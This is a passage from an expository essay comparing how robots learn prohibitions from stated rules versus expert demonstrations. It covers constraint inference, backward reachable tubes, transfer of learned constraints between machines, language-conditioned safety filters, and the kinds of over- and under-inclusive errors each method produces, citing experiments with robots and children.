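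The work of teaching a model language is easier to share. Once a model can read English, it can use that ability for every later prohibition, and the owner of a robot built on a pre-trained language model has to do only a small part of the training. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) applies the same idea to enforcement. Its method trains a single safety filter that takes the constraint as text, rather than a separate filter for each constraint. The filter is also meant to handle several constraints at once and constraints that were not in its training.

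However, general reading ability may not be enough for a model to obey prohibitions. Li and colleagues had to give the robot model π0.5 about five more hours of training before it obeyed most exclusions.

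## Whether a prohibition carries over to a new environment

Teaching a prohibition is much more useful if the agent still respects it after something changes. The kitchen robot could face four kinds of change. The owner may give it a new task, such as fetching a book. The layout may change because the owner moves the rug or takes the robot to another house. The robot may get a new body, or its old one may respond differently because it is carrying a heavy tray. The robot may also not perceive the same features as its teacher, as when the owner mentions the colour of the rug to a robot that only measures distances.

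Whether a prohibition carries over better when stated or when demonstrated depends on which of these changes occurs. The evidence comes from mathematical results about constraint inference and reward learning, robot experiments that tested only stated prohibitions, and a game in which people taught each other which objects were valuable. Only the game study compared words with demonstrations, and it involved no real prohibitions.

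### New tasks and new rooms

A learner that stores a prohibition as a penalty can stop obeying it when the task changes. Suppose the robot infers from the expert's detour that crossing the rug adds a penalty of 3, which brings the short route's total penalty to 7. The detour, at 6, is still better. But if someone blocks the detour, the long way round totals 8, and the robot drives over the rug. A robot that had learned a constraint would take the long way. Liu and colleagues point out that a constraint rules out the forbidden state whatever the rewards and however the environment responds, while a penalty may or may not keep the agent away.

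Demonstrations of several tasks help the learner find a constraint that is not specific to any one of them, as in Kim and colleagues' maze. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) describes a method that splits the expert's apparent goal into a task reward and a constraint that stays the same across tasks. The aim is for a robot that learned to carry one object on a tray to follow the same constraint with objects that slide or tip differently.

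Whether a learned constraint carries over to a new layout depends on whether it applies to a position or a feature. If the learner has forbidden a position on the floor, the ban stays there when the owner moves the rug. A ban on a feature, such as "on a rug", moves with the rug, but the learner must have picked the right feature, and the robot in the original kitchen could not tell whether the ban concerned the rug or the lamp. Stating the prohibition in a sentence identifies the feature. HazardWorld's agent, for instance, could apply familiar kinds of rules on new boards and with a changed reward.

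The agent still has to recognise the named object in its new surroundings, and this can fail. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tests a filter on a simulated robot arm. The filter receives camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box", and overrides movements it classifies as unsafe. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained it on a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book. They then put two objects in each scene, named one as the object to avoid, and had the arm's ordinary controller move it towards one or the other. A good filter would prevent contact with the named object and allow contact with the other.

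| Objects in the scene | Hit the named object | Touched the object nobody had mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 26% | 74% |
| New (moka pot, yellow book, white box) | 52% | 60% |

With new objects, the filter hardly distinguished between the forbidden object and the permitted one. The large pre-trained model that processed the images and sentences had probably seen moka pots before, but the filter had learned to connect words with safe movements for only three objects, and that connection did not carry over well. The filter did better in a block-stacking task, where the sentence named the block to pick up next. With two new colours in a stack of three, the arm picked up the right blocks in 82% of runs, about the same as with the original colours. In a stack of four, new colours lowered the figure from 64% to 44%.

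### The car and the tree

A new body causes a different problem, especially for demonstrations. Suppose an expert drives through a forest without hitting a tree. The failure set contains only the states in which the car has already hit a tree. The backward reachable tube also contains the states from which a crash is unavoidable. A car 10 metres from a tree and heading for it at 72 km/h is in the tube because it cannot stop in time.

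The tube depends on the machine. If the driver can only brake, a vehicle at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 72 km/h, a car that decelerates at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres, and a lorry with half that deceleration needs 50. If both are 40 metres from the tree, the lorry is in its tube because it cannot stop in time, but the car is not.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that an ideal learner recovers the tube from safe demonstrations, rather than the failure set, even though the expert was trying to avoid the tree.

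Their proof starts with a lemma about the expert. Let F be the failure set, P(π) the performance of a policy π, and J(π, X) the time that π can expect to spend in a set of states X. Then

$$\underset{\pi:\;J(\pi,\,F)=0}{\arg\max}\;P(\pi)\;=\;\underset{\pi:\;J(\pi,\,\mathrm{BRT}(F))=0}{\arg\max}\;P(\pi).$$

The best policy that avoids the failure set is also the best policy that avoids the whole tube, because both rules allow exactly the same policies. Anyone who enters the tube ends up in the failure set, so a driver who never hits the tree never enters the tube. The tube also includes the failure set, so a driver who avoids the tube never hits the tree.

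The rule behind a demonstration may not be identifiable from the demonstration itself. A lorry driver who is thinking only of the tree will drive the same way as one who has a rule about keeping 50 metres away at 72 km/h, so no number of recordings from that lorry can show which the driver had in mind.

The theorem then describes what an idealised learner concludes. It begins with no constraint and trains an agent that pursues the reward while keeping its behaviour as varied as possible, much as in the maximum entropy model of the expert. It then trains a classifier to separate the agent's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier assigns each state s the cost

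$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{agent}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \{s:\hat c(s)=\infty\}=\mathrm{BRT}(F),$$

where ρ measures how often each of them visits s. The agent has no constraint and varies its behaviour, so it visits every state at least occasionally and the top of the fraction is never zero. By the lemma, the expert never enters the tube. The bottom of the fraction is therefore zero there, which makes the cost infinite. The expert also varies its behaviour and visits every state outside the tube now and then, so the cost of those states is finite.

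A real expert leaves plenty of safe ground unvisited, and this learner would forbid that too. Qadri and colleagues reduce the problem by pooling demonstrations of many tasks, but the best possible result is still the tube. They define the tube to include states from which only the worst possible gust of wind would cause a crash, so the proof assumes an expert who won't take even that risk.

A simulation checked the result with two cars and a circular obstacle of radius 1. Both cars moved forward at a base speed of 0.6. The agile one could add or subtract up to 1.5, and the sluggish one up to 0.7, with the same limits on how fast they could turn. A disturbance could push either car forward, backward or sideways at up to 0.6. The agile car could therefore back away from the obstacle at 0.9, while the sluggish one could manage only 0.1 and might still be pushed into it.

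For each car, the researchers trained experts using the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They gave these to Kim and colleagues' multi-task method, without any information about the obstacle. They separately calculated each car's true tube with a standard numerical solver. The learned regions resembled the tubes, and the sluggish car's region was larger, although the obstacle was the same. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to areas the experts had rarely visited. They stopped at about 200 tasks because the method has to train a new agent for each one.

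The agile car's tube was nearly the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues think the problem had gone unnoticed because researchers on constraint inference often use agile machines. Anwar and colleagues, for example, used a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to stay out of the region behind it. A walking robot can probably stop within a few steps, so its tube would be barely larger than the region itself. Anwar's team treats a constraint as part of the environment, like a speed limit that applies to every vehicle, and gave the robot's rule to a simpler robot and to a copy of the original with two legs disabled.

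### Moving a learned constraint to another machine

Qadri and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens when one machine uses a constraint learned from another, but they did not test this by training one car on another's constraint. If the demonstrations come from a sluggish machine and the learner is agile, the learner will be too cautious. A car that learned from lorry drivers would keep 50 metres from a tree at 72 km/h, although 25 would be enough. It would never hit the tree, but it would be slow. If every way through the forest involved positions and speeds from which a lorry could not avoid a crash, the car would find no permitted route.

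Transfer also works in the reverse direction, from an agile machine to a lorry. If the demonstrations come from a machine so agile that its tube is the same as the failure set, the learner recovers the tree itself, and a lorry can plan around the tree using its own braking limits. By the lemma, the lorry then drives as it would under a constraint learned from lorries. But it has to plan ahead, because if it only checked whether its present state was forbidden, it would start braking too late.

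Qadri and colleagues add that a constraint learned from a moderately agile machine would still make a sluggish one too cautious. This does not seem to follow from their lemma. The lorry has to stay out of its own tube, which contains the car's, so forbidding the car's tube rules out nothing the lorry could safely do. Even if the expert's machine is not perfectly agile, its constraint will not make the learner's too cautious as long as the expert's machine can do everything the learner's can. If one machine brakes better and the other turns better, the constraint learned from either may forbid states that the other could handle.

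Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set by recording experts on machines with varied dynamics. The learner would infer a constraint from each machine's recordings and forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. This intersection of the tubes should come close to the failure set, but they leave testing the method to future work. Adding the lorry's recordings to the car's would not help, because every state in the car's tube is also in the lorry's and the intersection is just the car's tube. The method should work best with at least one very agile machine, or with machines that are clumsy in different ways.

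Learning the tube helps as long as the machine stays the same. The expert's driving already reflects when it is too late to brake, so the learner doesn't have to discover this for itself. Qadri and colleagues expect this to speed up the search for a good policy.

### Naming the tree

"Do not hit the tree" specifies the failure set directly. The instruction applies equally to a car, a lorry or a bicycle, and it doesn't need rephrasing when a robot gets new wheels. But the robot must then work out when a collision becomes unavoidable, which a demonstration from the same robot would already have shown.

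*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for a wheeled robot. When the owner says "Don't drive over the rug", a vision model finds the rug in the camera image, and the system adds the rug's area on the floor map to the failure set. It then calculates the tube from the robot's limits on speed and turning, starting from its previous calculation to save time. The robot follows its ordinary route planner until it is about to enter the tube, when a safety controller takes over and steers it away.

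In two simulated rooms, the researchers compared this system with the same planner using the same marked area but without a tube. In a hallway, the planner alone slowed down in front of the rug, failed to find another way and drove over it. In a room with an exercise corner, its run ended in a collision. The full system obeyed the instruction in both rooms, though in the hallway the safety controller was in charge 62% of the time. A real robot with the full system also kept out of an area marked with caution tape. It took 26 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 18 for a robot that drove straight through the tape.

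These results show that reading the sentence correctly isn't enough if the machine can't work out the consequences for its own movements. Working them out also takes time. In one test, the robot was already on its way when the owner told it to avoid the exercise mat. The full system avoided the mat when the instruction came after 9 seconds, but not entirely when it came after 12, because updating the tube took about 3 seconds.

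The failure set also depends on the wording, so even an exact tube can surround the wrong area. When the researchers said "floormat and weights", the system marked an area 0.83 times the true size. When they said "exercise station", it marked most of the room, about four times the true area.

The system also needs an accurate model of how the robot moves. Feng and colleagues' filter needs one too, because it simulates the robot's possible movements before allowing a command. With either system, an owner who buys a heavier robot could keep the old sentences, but someone would have to supply a new model of how the new robot moves.

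### When learned behaviour fits a new environment

A related difficulty arises when the learner already knows the constraint and has to infer the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a reward learned this way will still produce the right behaviour under new dynamics or different limits. Their theorem is about learning rewards rather than inferring constraints, but it matters for any agent that learns its task from an expert and its prohibitions from words.

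The simplest example has two actions and a limit on how often the agent may choose one of them. A courier, for instance, may use a toll road on at most three quarters of trips, and uses it on exactly three quarters. Under the maximum entropy model, this behavior is consistent with any reward advantage for the toll road of about 1.1 or more. Without the limit, a courier with a true advantage of 2 would use the toll road on 88% of trips, while one with an advantage of 1.1 would still use it on about three quarters. An observer can't tell these couriers apart until the limit is lifted.

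Rewards are ambiguous even without a limit. One can add a bonus η(s) for each state and subtract the discounted bonus of the state the agent expects to reach next:

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\eta(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

Over a whole trajectory, all the bonuses cancel except the one for the starting state, so the best behaviour stays the same. But if the floor becomes slippery, the agent reaches different states from the ones assumed in the subtraction, so the bonuses no longer cancel and the learned reward may lead to the wrong behaviour.

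The theorem says that a learned reward is sure to give the right behaviour for every small change in the dynamics and every setting of the limits if and only if

$$\{\text{rewards that fit the expert}\}\;\subseteq\;\{\,r_E+k:\;k\in\mathbb R\,\},$$

where r_E is the expert's true reward. In other words, the demonstrations must determine the reward completely, except for a constant k added everywhere. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the expert is optimal for some reward under consideration and that the model always gives a single best policy.

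One direction of the proof is easy, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no decision. For the other direction, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour loosen all the limits until they no longer matter, which leaves only the ambiguity about bonuses. They then show that, however small the permitted change in dynamics, there are two versions of the environment where only constant bonuses cancel in both. A reward that gives the right behaviour in both versions can therefore differ from the true one only by a constant.

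If the reward could be any function of states and actions, and there is more than one state, demonstrations from a single environment never meet this condition, so the learner needs some information about the reward in advance. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test for whether that information is enough, and they tried it on a grid of 36 squares with two restricted areas. One learner was given the information that only the 20 squares around the edge could carry a reward, while another allowed a reward on any square. They also trained a version of each that ignored the restrictions and explained the expert's behaviour by the reward alone. The table shows how much worse than the expert each did, by the expert's own measure, after the researchers lifted the restrictions.

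| What the learner knew | Reward only on the edge | Reward on any square |
|---|---|---|
| The restrictions | less than 0.000001 | 0.0017 |
| Nothing about the restrictions | 0.29 | 0.59 |

Learners that knew the restrictions did far better, even when they knew little about the reward. This is a reason to tell an agent its prohibitions separately when it will learn the task by watching, since it may otherwise mistake the effects of a rule for part of the expert's goal.

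Qadri and colleagues hope that demonstrations under varied dynamics will help with constraints, as they do with rewards. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show that two experts with the same reward are enough for transfer to any dynamics, provided the experts' environments differ enough. With one expert, they can guarantee transfer only to small changes in the dynamics. Because such demonstrations are hard to collect, the learner in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) samples every available environment first and then requests demonstrations where they would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. The paper reports that this greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed.

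### When teacher and learner see different things

Sentences have the advantage when the layout or the machine changes, but they can lose it if teacher and learner perceive different features. In 2020, Sumers and colleagues tested this with an earlier version of their teaching game, in which teachers also used either messages or demonstrations. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles had positive values, squares had negative values and triangles were worth nothing, while colour determined how large the value was.

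All the teachers could see what each object was worth. Half also saw its colour and shape, as the learner did, while the others saw only its value. The table gives the average final scores of the 164 pairs.

| What the teacher saw | Teaching by message | Teaching by demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Values, colours and shapes | 100 | 98 |
| Values only | 59 | 105 |

People who played alone with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the colours and shapes barely helped learners. As in the later 2023 experiment, these teachers described positions on the screen instead. Demonstrators needed only the values to play well, and their learners, who could see the colours and shapes, worked out the pattern themselves.

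When teachers could see everything, their messages conveyed finer distinctions than demonstrations did. Only learners who received these messages gave enough weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles, while learners who had watched demonstrations tended to like circles in general. Sumers and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are more robust and language is more precise, and they suggest starting with demonstrations and then correcting the details in words.

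Similarly, an owner often doesn't know what a robot's sensors detect. "Keep off the red rug" is useless to a robot that can't see colour, but if the owner walks around the rug, the robot can look for some other difference between the floor the owner used and the floor the owner avoided. This works only if the robot can detect such a difference. Santos and colleagues note that a mapping system based on shape alone can't tell a rug from open floor. A robot with only such a system could learn to avoid the place where the rug lies, but it would drive over the next rug it came to.

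### Instructions and descriptions

How well a stated rule transfers also depends on the kind of sentence the teacher uses. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which tell the listener what to do, from descriptions, which tell the listener what is good or bad. A mushroom-picking guide might give the instruction "take the spotted red one" or the description "blue ones are bad". The instruction is a partial policy, because it applies only when a spotted red mushroom is available. The description gives partial information about the reward, which the listener can combine with other facts in any patch.

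In their model, a helpful speaker considers how many choices the listener will make before getting more advice. They call this number the horizon, H, and the value of an utterance u is

$$U(u)=\frac1H\,U_{\text{present}}(u)+\Big(1-\frac1H\Big)U_{\text{future}}(u).$$

U_present is the reward the listener can expect in the present patch, and U_future is the average over patches they might visit later. When H is 1, the speaker is supervising a single choice, so only the present patch counts. As H grows, later patches come to outweigh the present one.

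The researchers simulated this with nine kinds of mushroom in patches of three. Listeners earned more from instructions at short horizons, because the speaker could name the best mushroom in the patch. They earned more from descriptions at longer horizons. A listener who has learned only to take the spotted red mushroom has to choose at random in a patch without one, while a listener who knows that blue is bad can still use that knowledge.

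People make much the same choice. In an experiment, 99 participants each guided 28 tourists by choosing advice from menus. They preferred instructions for tourists who would visit only the patch on the screen, and descriptions for those who would go on to other patches alone. The researchers then built a listener that estimated from each utterance how far ahead the speaker was thinking. It treated an instruction, for example, mainly as advice about the present patch. This listener earned an average of 0.94 on future patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took every utterance literally.

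The model covers single choices, not sequences of movements, and a description in it only assigns points to a feature, but the distinction between instructions and descriptions is still useful for prohibitions. "Start braking 50 metres before the tree" is an instruction that suits the lorry at 72 km/h but makes the car too cautious, as would a constraint learned from the lorry's driver. "Hitting the tree is not allowed" describes the outcome to avoid, so each vehicle can work out its own braking distance. An owner standing next to the robot can say "not that way", but one leaving it alone in the house for a week would do better to explain that rugs must stay clean, which also covers rugs the robot has not yet seen.

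## The errors each method invites

A learner can get a prohibition wrong by learning a rule that forbids more than the teacher intended (over-inclusive) or less (under-inclusive). If the owner says "keep off the rug", a robot that also refuses to cross the mat has learned an over-inclusive rule, while one that drives over the rug in the hall has learned an under-inclusive one. Words and demonstrations can each lead to both kinds of error, but for different reasons. Most of the evidence comes from simulations of constraint inference and from experiments with children. No experiment has counted the errors each method produces on the same prohibitions, so comparing the methods depends partly on argument.

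### Errors from words

| Cause | Example | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong referent | Told to keep off the rug, the robot avoids the mat and drives over the rug | Both |
| Term broader than the purpose | "Don't touch the knives" stops the robot from putting butter knives in the dishwasher | Over-inclusive |
| Term narrower than the purpose | The same rule lets the robot hand a toddler the scissors | Under-inclusive |
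| Omitted exception | "Keep the back door shut" still applies when the kitchen is on fire | Over-inclusive |
| Unmentioned hazard | The owner mentions the rug but not the cable trailing across the floor | Under-inclusive |
| Vague threshold | "Don't go too near the baby" keeps one robot out of the room and lets another come within 10 cm | Either |
| Literal compliance that defeats the purpose | A car keeps its distance from other cars by driving off the road | Under-inclusive: the rule leaves a harmful way to comply |

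The rule about knives is both too broad and too narrow, because the owner wants to prevent cuts and "knife" only roughly matches the things that cut. The rule gives the wrong answer for a butter knife even though a butter knife is clearly a knife, whereas in Hart's borderline cases it is unclear whether the word applies, such as whether roller skates in the park count as a "vehicle". Small changes of wording can also reverse the direction of an error, as when Santos and colleagues' robot marked out too much floor for "exercise station" and too little for "floormat and weights".

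*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a driving simulation, built from recordings of German motorways, in which an agent had to keep a minimum distance from other cars. Drivers are often advised to leave a two-second gap, which is 60 metres at the average speed in the recordings. When the researchers set the minimum at 40 or 60 metres, the agent frequently left the road to keep the gap, although staying on the road was part of its task. They settled on 20 metres. The agent received the rule as a cost function, so the error cannot have come from misinterpreting a sentence, and a perfect translation of "keep 60 metres away from other cars" would have led to the same behaviour.

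### Errors from demonstrations

| Cause | Example | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominal reward | The expert dislikes the feel of the rug, and the robot concludes that the rug is forbidden | Usually over-inclusive |
| Habit read as a rule | The expert always passes the table on the left, so the robot never uses the right | Over-inclusive |
| Incidental feature | The robot avoids lamps and drives over rugs | Both |
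| Unvisited states | The expert never needs anything from the pantry, so the robot stays out of it | Over-inclusive |
| No temptation | The cat's bed is on a route the expert has no reason to take, so the robot never learns about it | Under-inclusive |
| Slips | The expert steps on the rug once while carrying a heavy pot, and the robot drops the ban | Usually under-inclusive |
| Experts who differ | Two cooks avoid the short route for different personal reasons, and the robot infers a shared rule | Either |

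A preference can imitate a prohibition closely. After three trips along the detour, the kitchen robot rated a ban on the short route 423 times as likely as no ban, but only because it assumed that the expert cared about nothing except travel cost. Suppose the expert actually dislikes the rug enough to raise the cost of the short route from 4 to 7. Without any ban, the probability of the detour on one trip is then

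$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-7}+e^{-6}+e^{-8}}\approx 0.67,$$

compared with 0.88 if the short route is forbidden. Over three trips, the ban explains the behaviour only 2.3 times as well as the dislike does. More trips would help, since an expert with this dislike would still take the short route about a quarter of the time, and one such trip would refute the ban. But if the dislike raised the cost to 9, the expert would take the short route only about once in 24 trips, and three detours would favour the ban by a factor of just 1.1.

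A wrong reward can also cause a learner to miss a real prohibition. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with one learned from examples, violations rose to about two to six times their original number across all five simulated walking tasks. In one task, they rose from 54 to 134 per 1,000 steps while the agent's reward also rose. The learner had missed part of the forbidden area, and the agent exploited that omission.

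The learner may be wrong about how the expert behaves rather than what the expert wants. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how far an expert can depart from several standard models of behaviour before a learner draws the wrong conclusion about the reward. The results are about rewards, but constraint inference relies on the same kind of behaviour model.

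One such departure occurs when the expert is competent but the controls are poor. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with experts whose interface forces them to move inefficiently. If the owner steers the robot with a remote control that can't make sharp turns, for instance, the robot will record wide curves around empty corners. The paper's method is designed to overcome this inefficiency, and it finds faster ways to complete the task than standard imitation does. Constraint inference would treat the same curves as evidence that the corners are forbidden. Each method would go wrong on the other's data, since a robot that attributed every detour to bad controls would cut straight across the rug.

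People also mistake habits for rules. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* recounts an experiment in which three-year-olds watched someone perform an arbitrary action with an unfamiliar object just once, then protested when another person used the object differently. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014) describes an older study in which children and chimpanzees learned to get a reward out of a box. When the box was transparent and some steps were visibly pointless, the chimpanzees skipped those steps, but the children copied every step. This may serve children well, since copying others helps them fit in, but a robot that does it will learn rules that don't exist.

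When some states go unvisited, a learner can behave correctly and still have the rule wrong. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference* also tested four algorithms on small grids with known forbidden squares. Three learned to behave much like the expert, but in most settings they inferred a forbidden area larger than the true one. Two of the algorithms were trained with a term meant to keep this area small, but it had little effect.

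Conversely, some demonstrations contain no evidence of a prohibition. When Chou and colleagues' algorithm looks for paths shorter than the expert's, it finds none if the expert walked in a straight line. It also failed to confirm that squares along the long straight edges of a forbidden area were forbidden, because no shorter path between two permitted points entered that part of the area at just one place.

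### Experts who slip and experts who disagree

For the 2022 benchmark, the researchers inserted random actions into the expert's behaviour in a simulated running task, until 20%, 50% or 80% of the recordings contained at least one violation. As the share grew, the trained agents broke the rule much more often and earned less reward without breaking it. Two algorithms that learn by distinguishing the expert's behaviour from the agent's were especially vulnerable. A maximum entropy method was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80%. Its performance had less room to fall, because agents trained with it broke the rule in 40% of runs of this task even with clean recordings.

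The researchers separately added random disturbances to the robot's movements. Small disturbances did little harm. Some agents broke the rule less often because the noise led the algorithm to infer a stricter constraint, so an over-inclusive error looked like an improvement in safety.

Chou and colleagues handle imperfect experts by assuming a limit on how inefficient they can be. If the expert's route costs c and may be up to a fraction δ worse than the best permitted route, the algorithm infers a violation only on routes that cost less than

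$$\frac{c}{1+\delta}.$$

In the kitchen example, the expert's detour scores 6 and the short route scores 4, where lower is better. If the robot assumes the expert may be 10% inefficient, it infers that any route scoring below about 5.5 must break a rule, including the short route. If it allows for 50% inefficiency, the limit falls to 4, the short route is no longer below it, and the robot learns nothing. The robot may therefore infer prohibitions that don't exist if it assumes the expert is too efficient, and miss real ones if it allows for too much inefficiency.

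A softer version of the algorithm was tested on people driving around an obstacle and between trees in a simulator. It treated any route with a cost below 90% of the driver's as certainly unsafe. Above that threshold, the probability of being unsafe fell as the route's cost approached the driver's. The resulting map was reasonable but had the highest error of all the experiments.

Noise is a particular problem for methods that look for moments when the expert is exactly at a limit. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025) point out that noisy recordings can make an expert seem to be at a limit when they are not, or hide the fact that they are at one. They replace the exact optimality conditions with penalties, which worked better on noisy demonstrations in three simulated systems than earlier ways of loosening the conditions. Their method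 is given the constraints and infers the expert's goal, so the results show only that the optimality conditions can be made more tolerant of noise.

Experts can also all obey the same rule while wanting different things. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated walkers on a grid of grass, rocks, water and plain ground. Half of the walkers liked grass and half liked rocks, but nobody could enter the water. The learner received 20 recorded walks in random order, without being told which type of walker had made each one. It assumed that the probability of a walk ξ that respects the shared constraint C was

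$$P(\xi\mid C)=\sum_{k}\pi_k\,\frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z_k(C)},$$

where k is the type of walker, π_k is the share of walkers of that type, R_k is what that type likes, and Z_k sums over all the walks C allows. The algorithm estimates which type probably made each walk, updates its estimate of what each type likes, and then forbids whichever unvisited square most improves the fit across all the walks. It repeats these steps until another ban would make little difference.

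Differences in demonstrators' preferences can even help such a learner. If one walker avoids grass and another seeks it out, grass can't be forbidden, and squares that both types avoid are more likely to be. The algorithm correctly identified water as forbidden, but it also forbade a few ordinary squares that neither type had any reason to visit.

On a grid of 25 squares, the mean squared error of the learned constraint was 0.027 for Shah's algorithm, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for the neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Most of this improvement probably came from something other than separating the walkers into two types, perhaps from learning what the walkers liked instead of taking the reward as given. In another of Shah's tests, over 50 repetitions, the algorithm had an error of 0.0233 when it allowed for two types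 and 0.0267 when it assumed only one. It found 95.5% of the forbidden squares with two types and 93.5% with one, a difference much smaller than the variation between repetitions.

Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold for adding a ban is too low, the algorithm forbids squares the walkers merely disliked. The user must also choose the number of types beforehand, which is hard when the recordings come from strangers.

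### Five hard cases

Some prohibitions are difficult for both methods. Bleach and vinegar give off chlorine gas when mixed, so a cleaning robot must never combine them. Suppose a cleaner who had never heard of the danger would mix them once in 100,000 sessions. By the earlier calculation, the robot would need about 460,000 recordings of careful cleaners to reach odds of 100 to 1 that mixing is forbidden. A robot that forbade everything it had never seen would avoid the mixture, but it would also avoid every harmless combination the cleaner hadn't used. One sentence from the owner would solve the problem, but the owner may not think to say it because mixing the two almost never comes up. The recordings contain no trace of the danger for the same reason.

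A robot that passes cups to a person in bed has to know how near their face is too near. "Not too close" doesn't specify a distance. "Stay 30 centimetres away" prevents the robot from holding a straw to the person's lips, but allows it to swing a full mug 31 centimetres from their nose. A nurse may be unable to state a better rule. According to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, medical experts explaining a procedure to novices typically leave out about 70% of the important decisions, probably because most of that knowledge is unconscious. In one assessment, structured questioning led surgeons to describe 22% more steps. These figures are about procedures, but a safe distance seems at least as hard to describe.

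The nurse can show the distance easily, but the robot learns the limit only from moments when moving closer would have been quicker. It may also put the limit in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier method, ICSDICE, on two tasks where the correct boundary was −3. They gave it the form of the constraint, so it had to estimate only the boundary. It estimated −1.23 in one task, which forbade a good deal of permitted ground, and −3.99 in the other, which allowed the robot to go too far. A limit learned from a clumsy arm might also be wider than a steadier arm needs.

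Both methods tend to miss emergency exceptions. An owner who says "keep the back door shut" is unlikely to add "unless there is a fire", and a year of recordings probably won't include one, so both methods produce an absolute ban. If the recordings do include a fire, a learner that infers hard constraints will treat the expert's opening the door as evidence that there was never a ban. A learner that infers soft constraints may learn that opening the door is fine as long as it is rare. A learner can find the real exception only if it takes the fire into account. Even then, one recording can't show whether the smoke, the alarm or the shouting triggers the exception, whereas the owner could have specified this in a few more words.

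Some rules forbid an action only when someone does it for the wrong reason. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) discusses a hospital doctor who sends a patient's record, with an X-ray, to a private practice the doctor owns. American privacy law allows this for treatment but not merely for profit. An observer sees the same action either way. Demonstrations by honest doctors would therefore teach a learner that sending records is allowed, and it might then send them for profit.

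Tschantz and colleagues propose a test that catches some violations. An auditor models the doctor's options as a Markov decision process in which the reward is the quality of the treatment. If no best plan for treating the patient includes sending the record, the doctor did not send it for treatment. A best plan can't include steps that add nothing, so if the X-ray already makes the diagnosis obvious, sending it to the practice fails the test. But if a second opinion would have helped, sending the record is consistent with both motives and the auditor can't be sure which one the doctor had. Stating the rule avoids part of this difficulty, because an agent told "use records only for treatment" can apply the rule to its own plans, assuming it can tell what they are for. An owner watching the agent may still be unable to tell from its actions why it used a record.

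A teacher may state a rule and then break it. Suppose a robot's owner says "keep off the rug" but walks across it every morning. A robot that learned only from watching would conclude that the rug is allowed, while one that had only heard the sentence would stay off it. Which robot is right depends on what the owner wants. The owner may be careless about a rule that matters, may have stopped caring about it, or may have meant it only for machines with dirty wheels.

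An experiment by Turner and colleagues comes fairly close to this conflict. They showed 44 three-year-olds videos of four adults getting toys out of puzzle boxes by a slow method with needless steps, followed by a fifth adult who used a quicker one. The four adults reacted to the quicker method with approval, disapproval or indifference, depending on the child's group. A control group saw both methods equally often. Children preferred the slow method in all three reaction groups, including the one where the adults approved of the quicker method. However, the adults expressed attitudes instead of stating a rule, and each group had only 11 children. Turner and colleagues also cite evidence that grown-ups tend to give more weight to what a group approves of than to what it does. Still, young children may well follow what people do when it conflicts with what those people approve of.

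### Where one method can check the other

The two methods are best at exposing each other's errors when one supplies a distinction the other lacks. In the original kitchen, the sentence shows that the lamp doesn't matter and the expert's detour shows that the mat is allowed, so anyone who compared the two would find both errors. More generally, if the expert follows the rule, anything the expert does is evidence against a reading of the words that forbids it. An expert who steers around the trailing cable can also reveal a hazard that nobody mentioned, provided the direct route was tempting. Watching the nurse gives the robot some idea of what "too near" means.

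Words can correct a learner that has mistaken a preference or habit for a rule. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (Li, Britvan and Tomasello, 2021), 104 children aged three and a half chose items for a tea party and then heard someone recommend different ones. Whether the speaker was an adult or another child, the children gave up their own choice more often when the speaker presented the recommendation as what people are supposed to do than when the speaker presented it as a personal preference. The same choice of teacup can follow from a norm or a preference, and a speaker can make clear which it is in a few words. An owner who says "I just don't like how the rug feels" could stop a robot from treating the rug as forbidden.

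Comparing instructions with demonstrations is a poor way to catch errors when the errors in both have the same cause. A hazard nobody has thought of is missing from the owner's instructions and usually from the expert's behaviour too. For example, ordinary instructions and recordings both leave out fires, so if both suggest that a door must always stay shut, that is hardly evidence that the ban is absolute. Similarly, a robot that can't distinguish a rug from the floor will misapply an instruction to stay off the rug and draw the wrong lesson from watching an expert walk around it.

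The two methods are more likely to miss the same hazard when their misses share a cause. Suppose each method misses 10% of the hazards in a house. If the misses were independent, both methods would miss 1% of the hazards. But if half of each method's misses are hazards that nobody in the house has considered, both will miss more than 5%, and comparing the methods carefully won't reduce that overlap.

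## How mistakes are noticed and corrected

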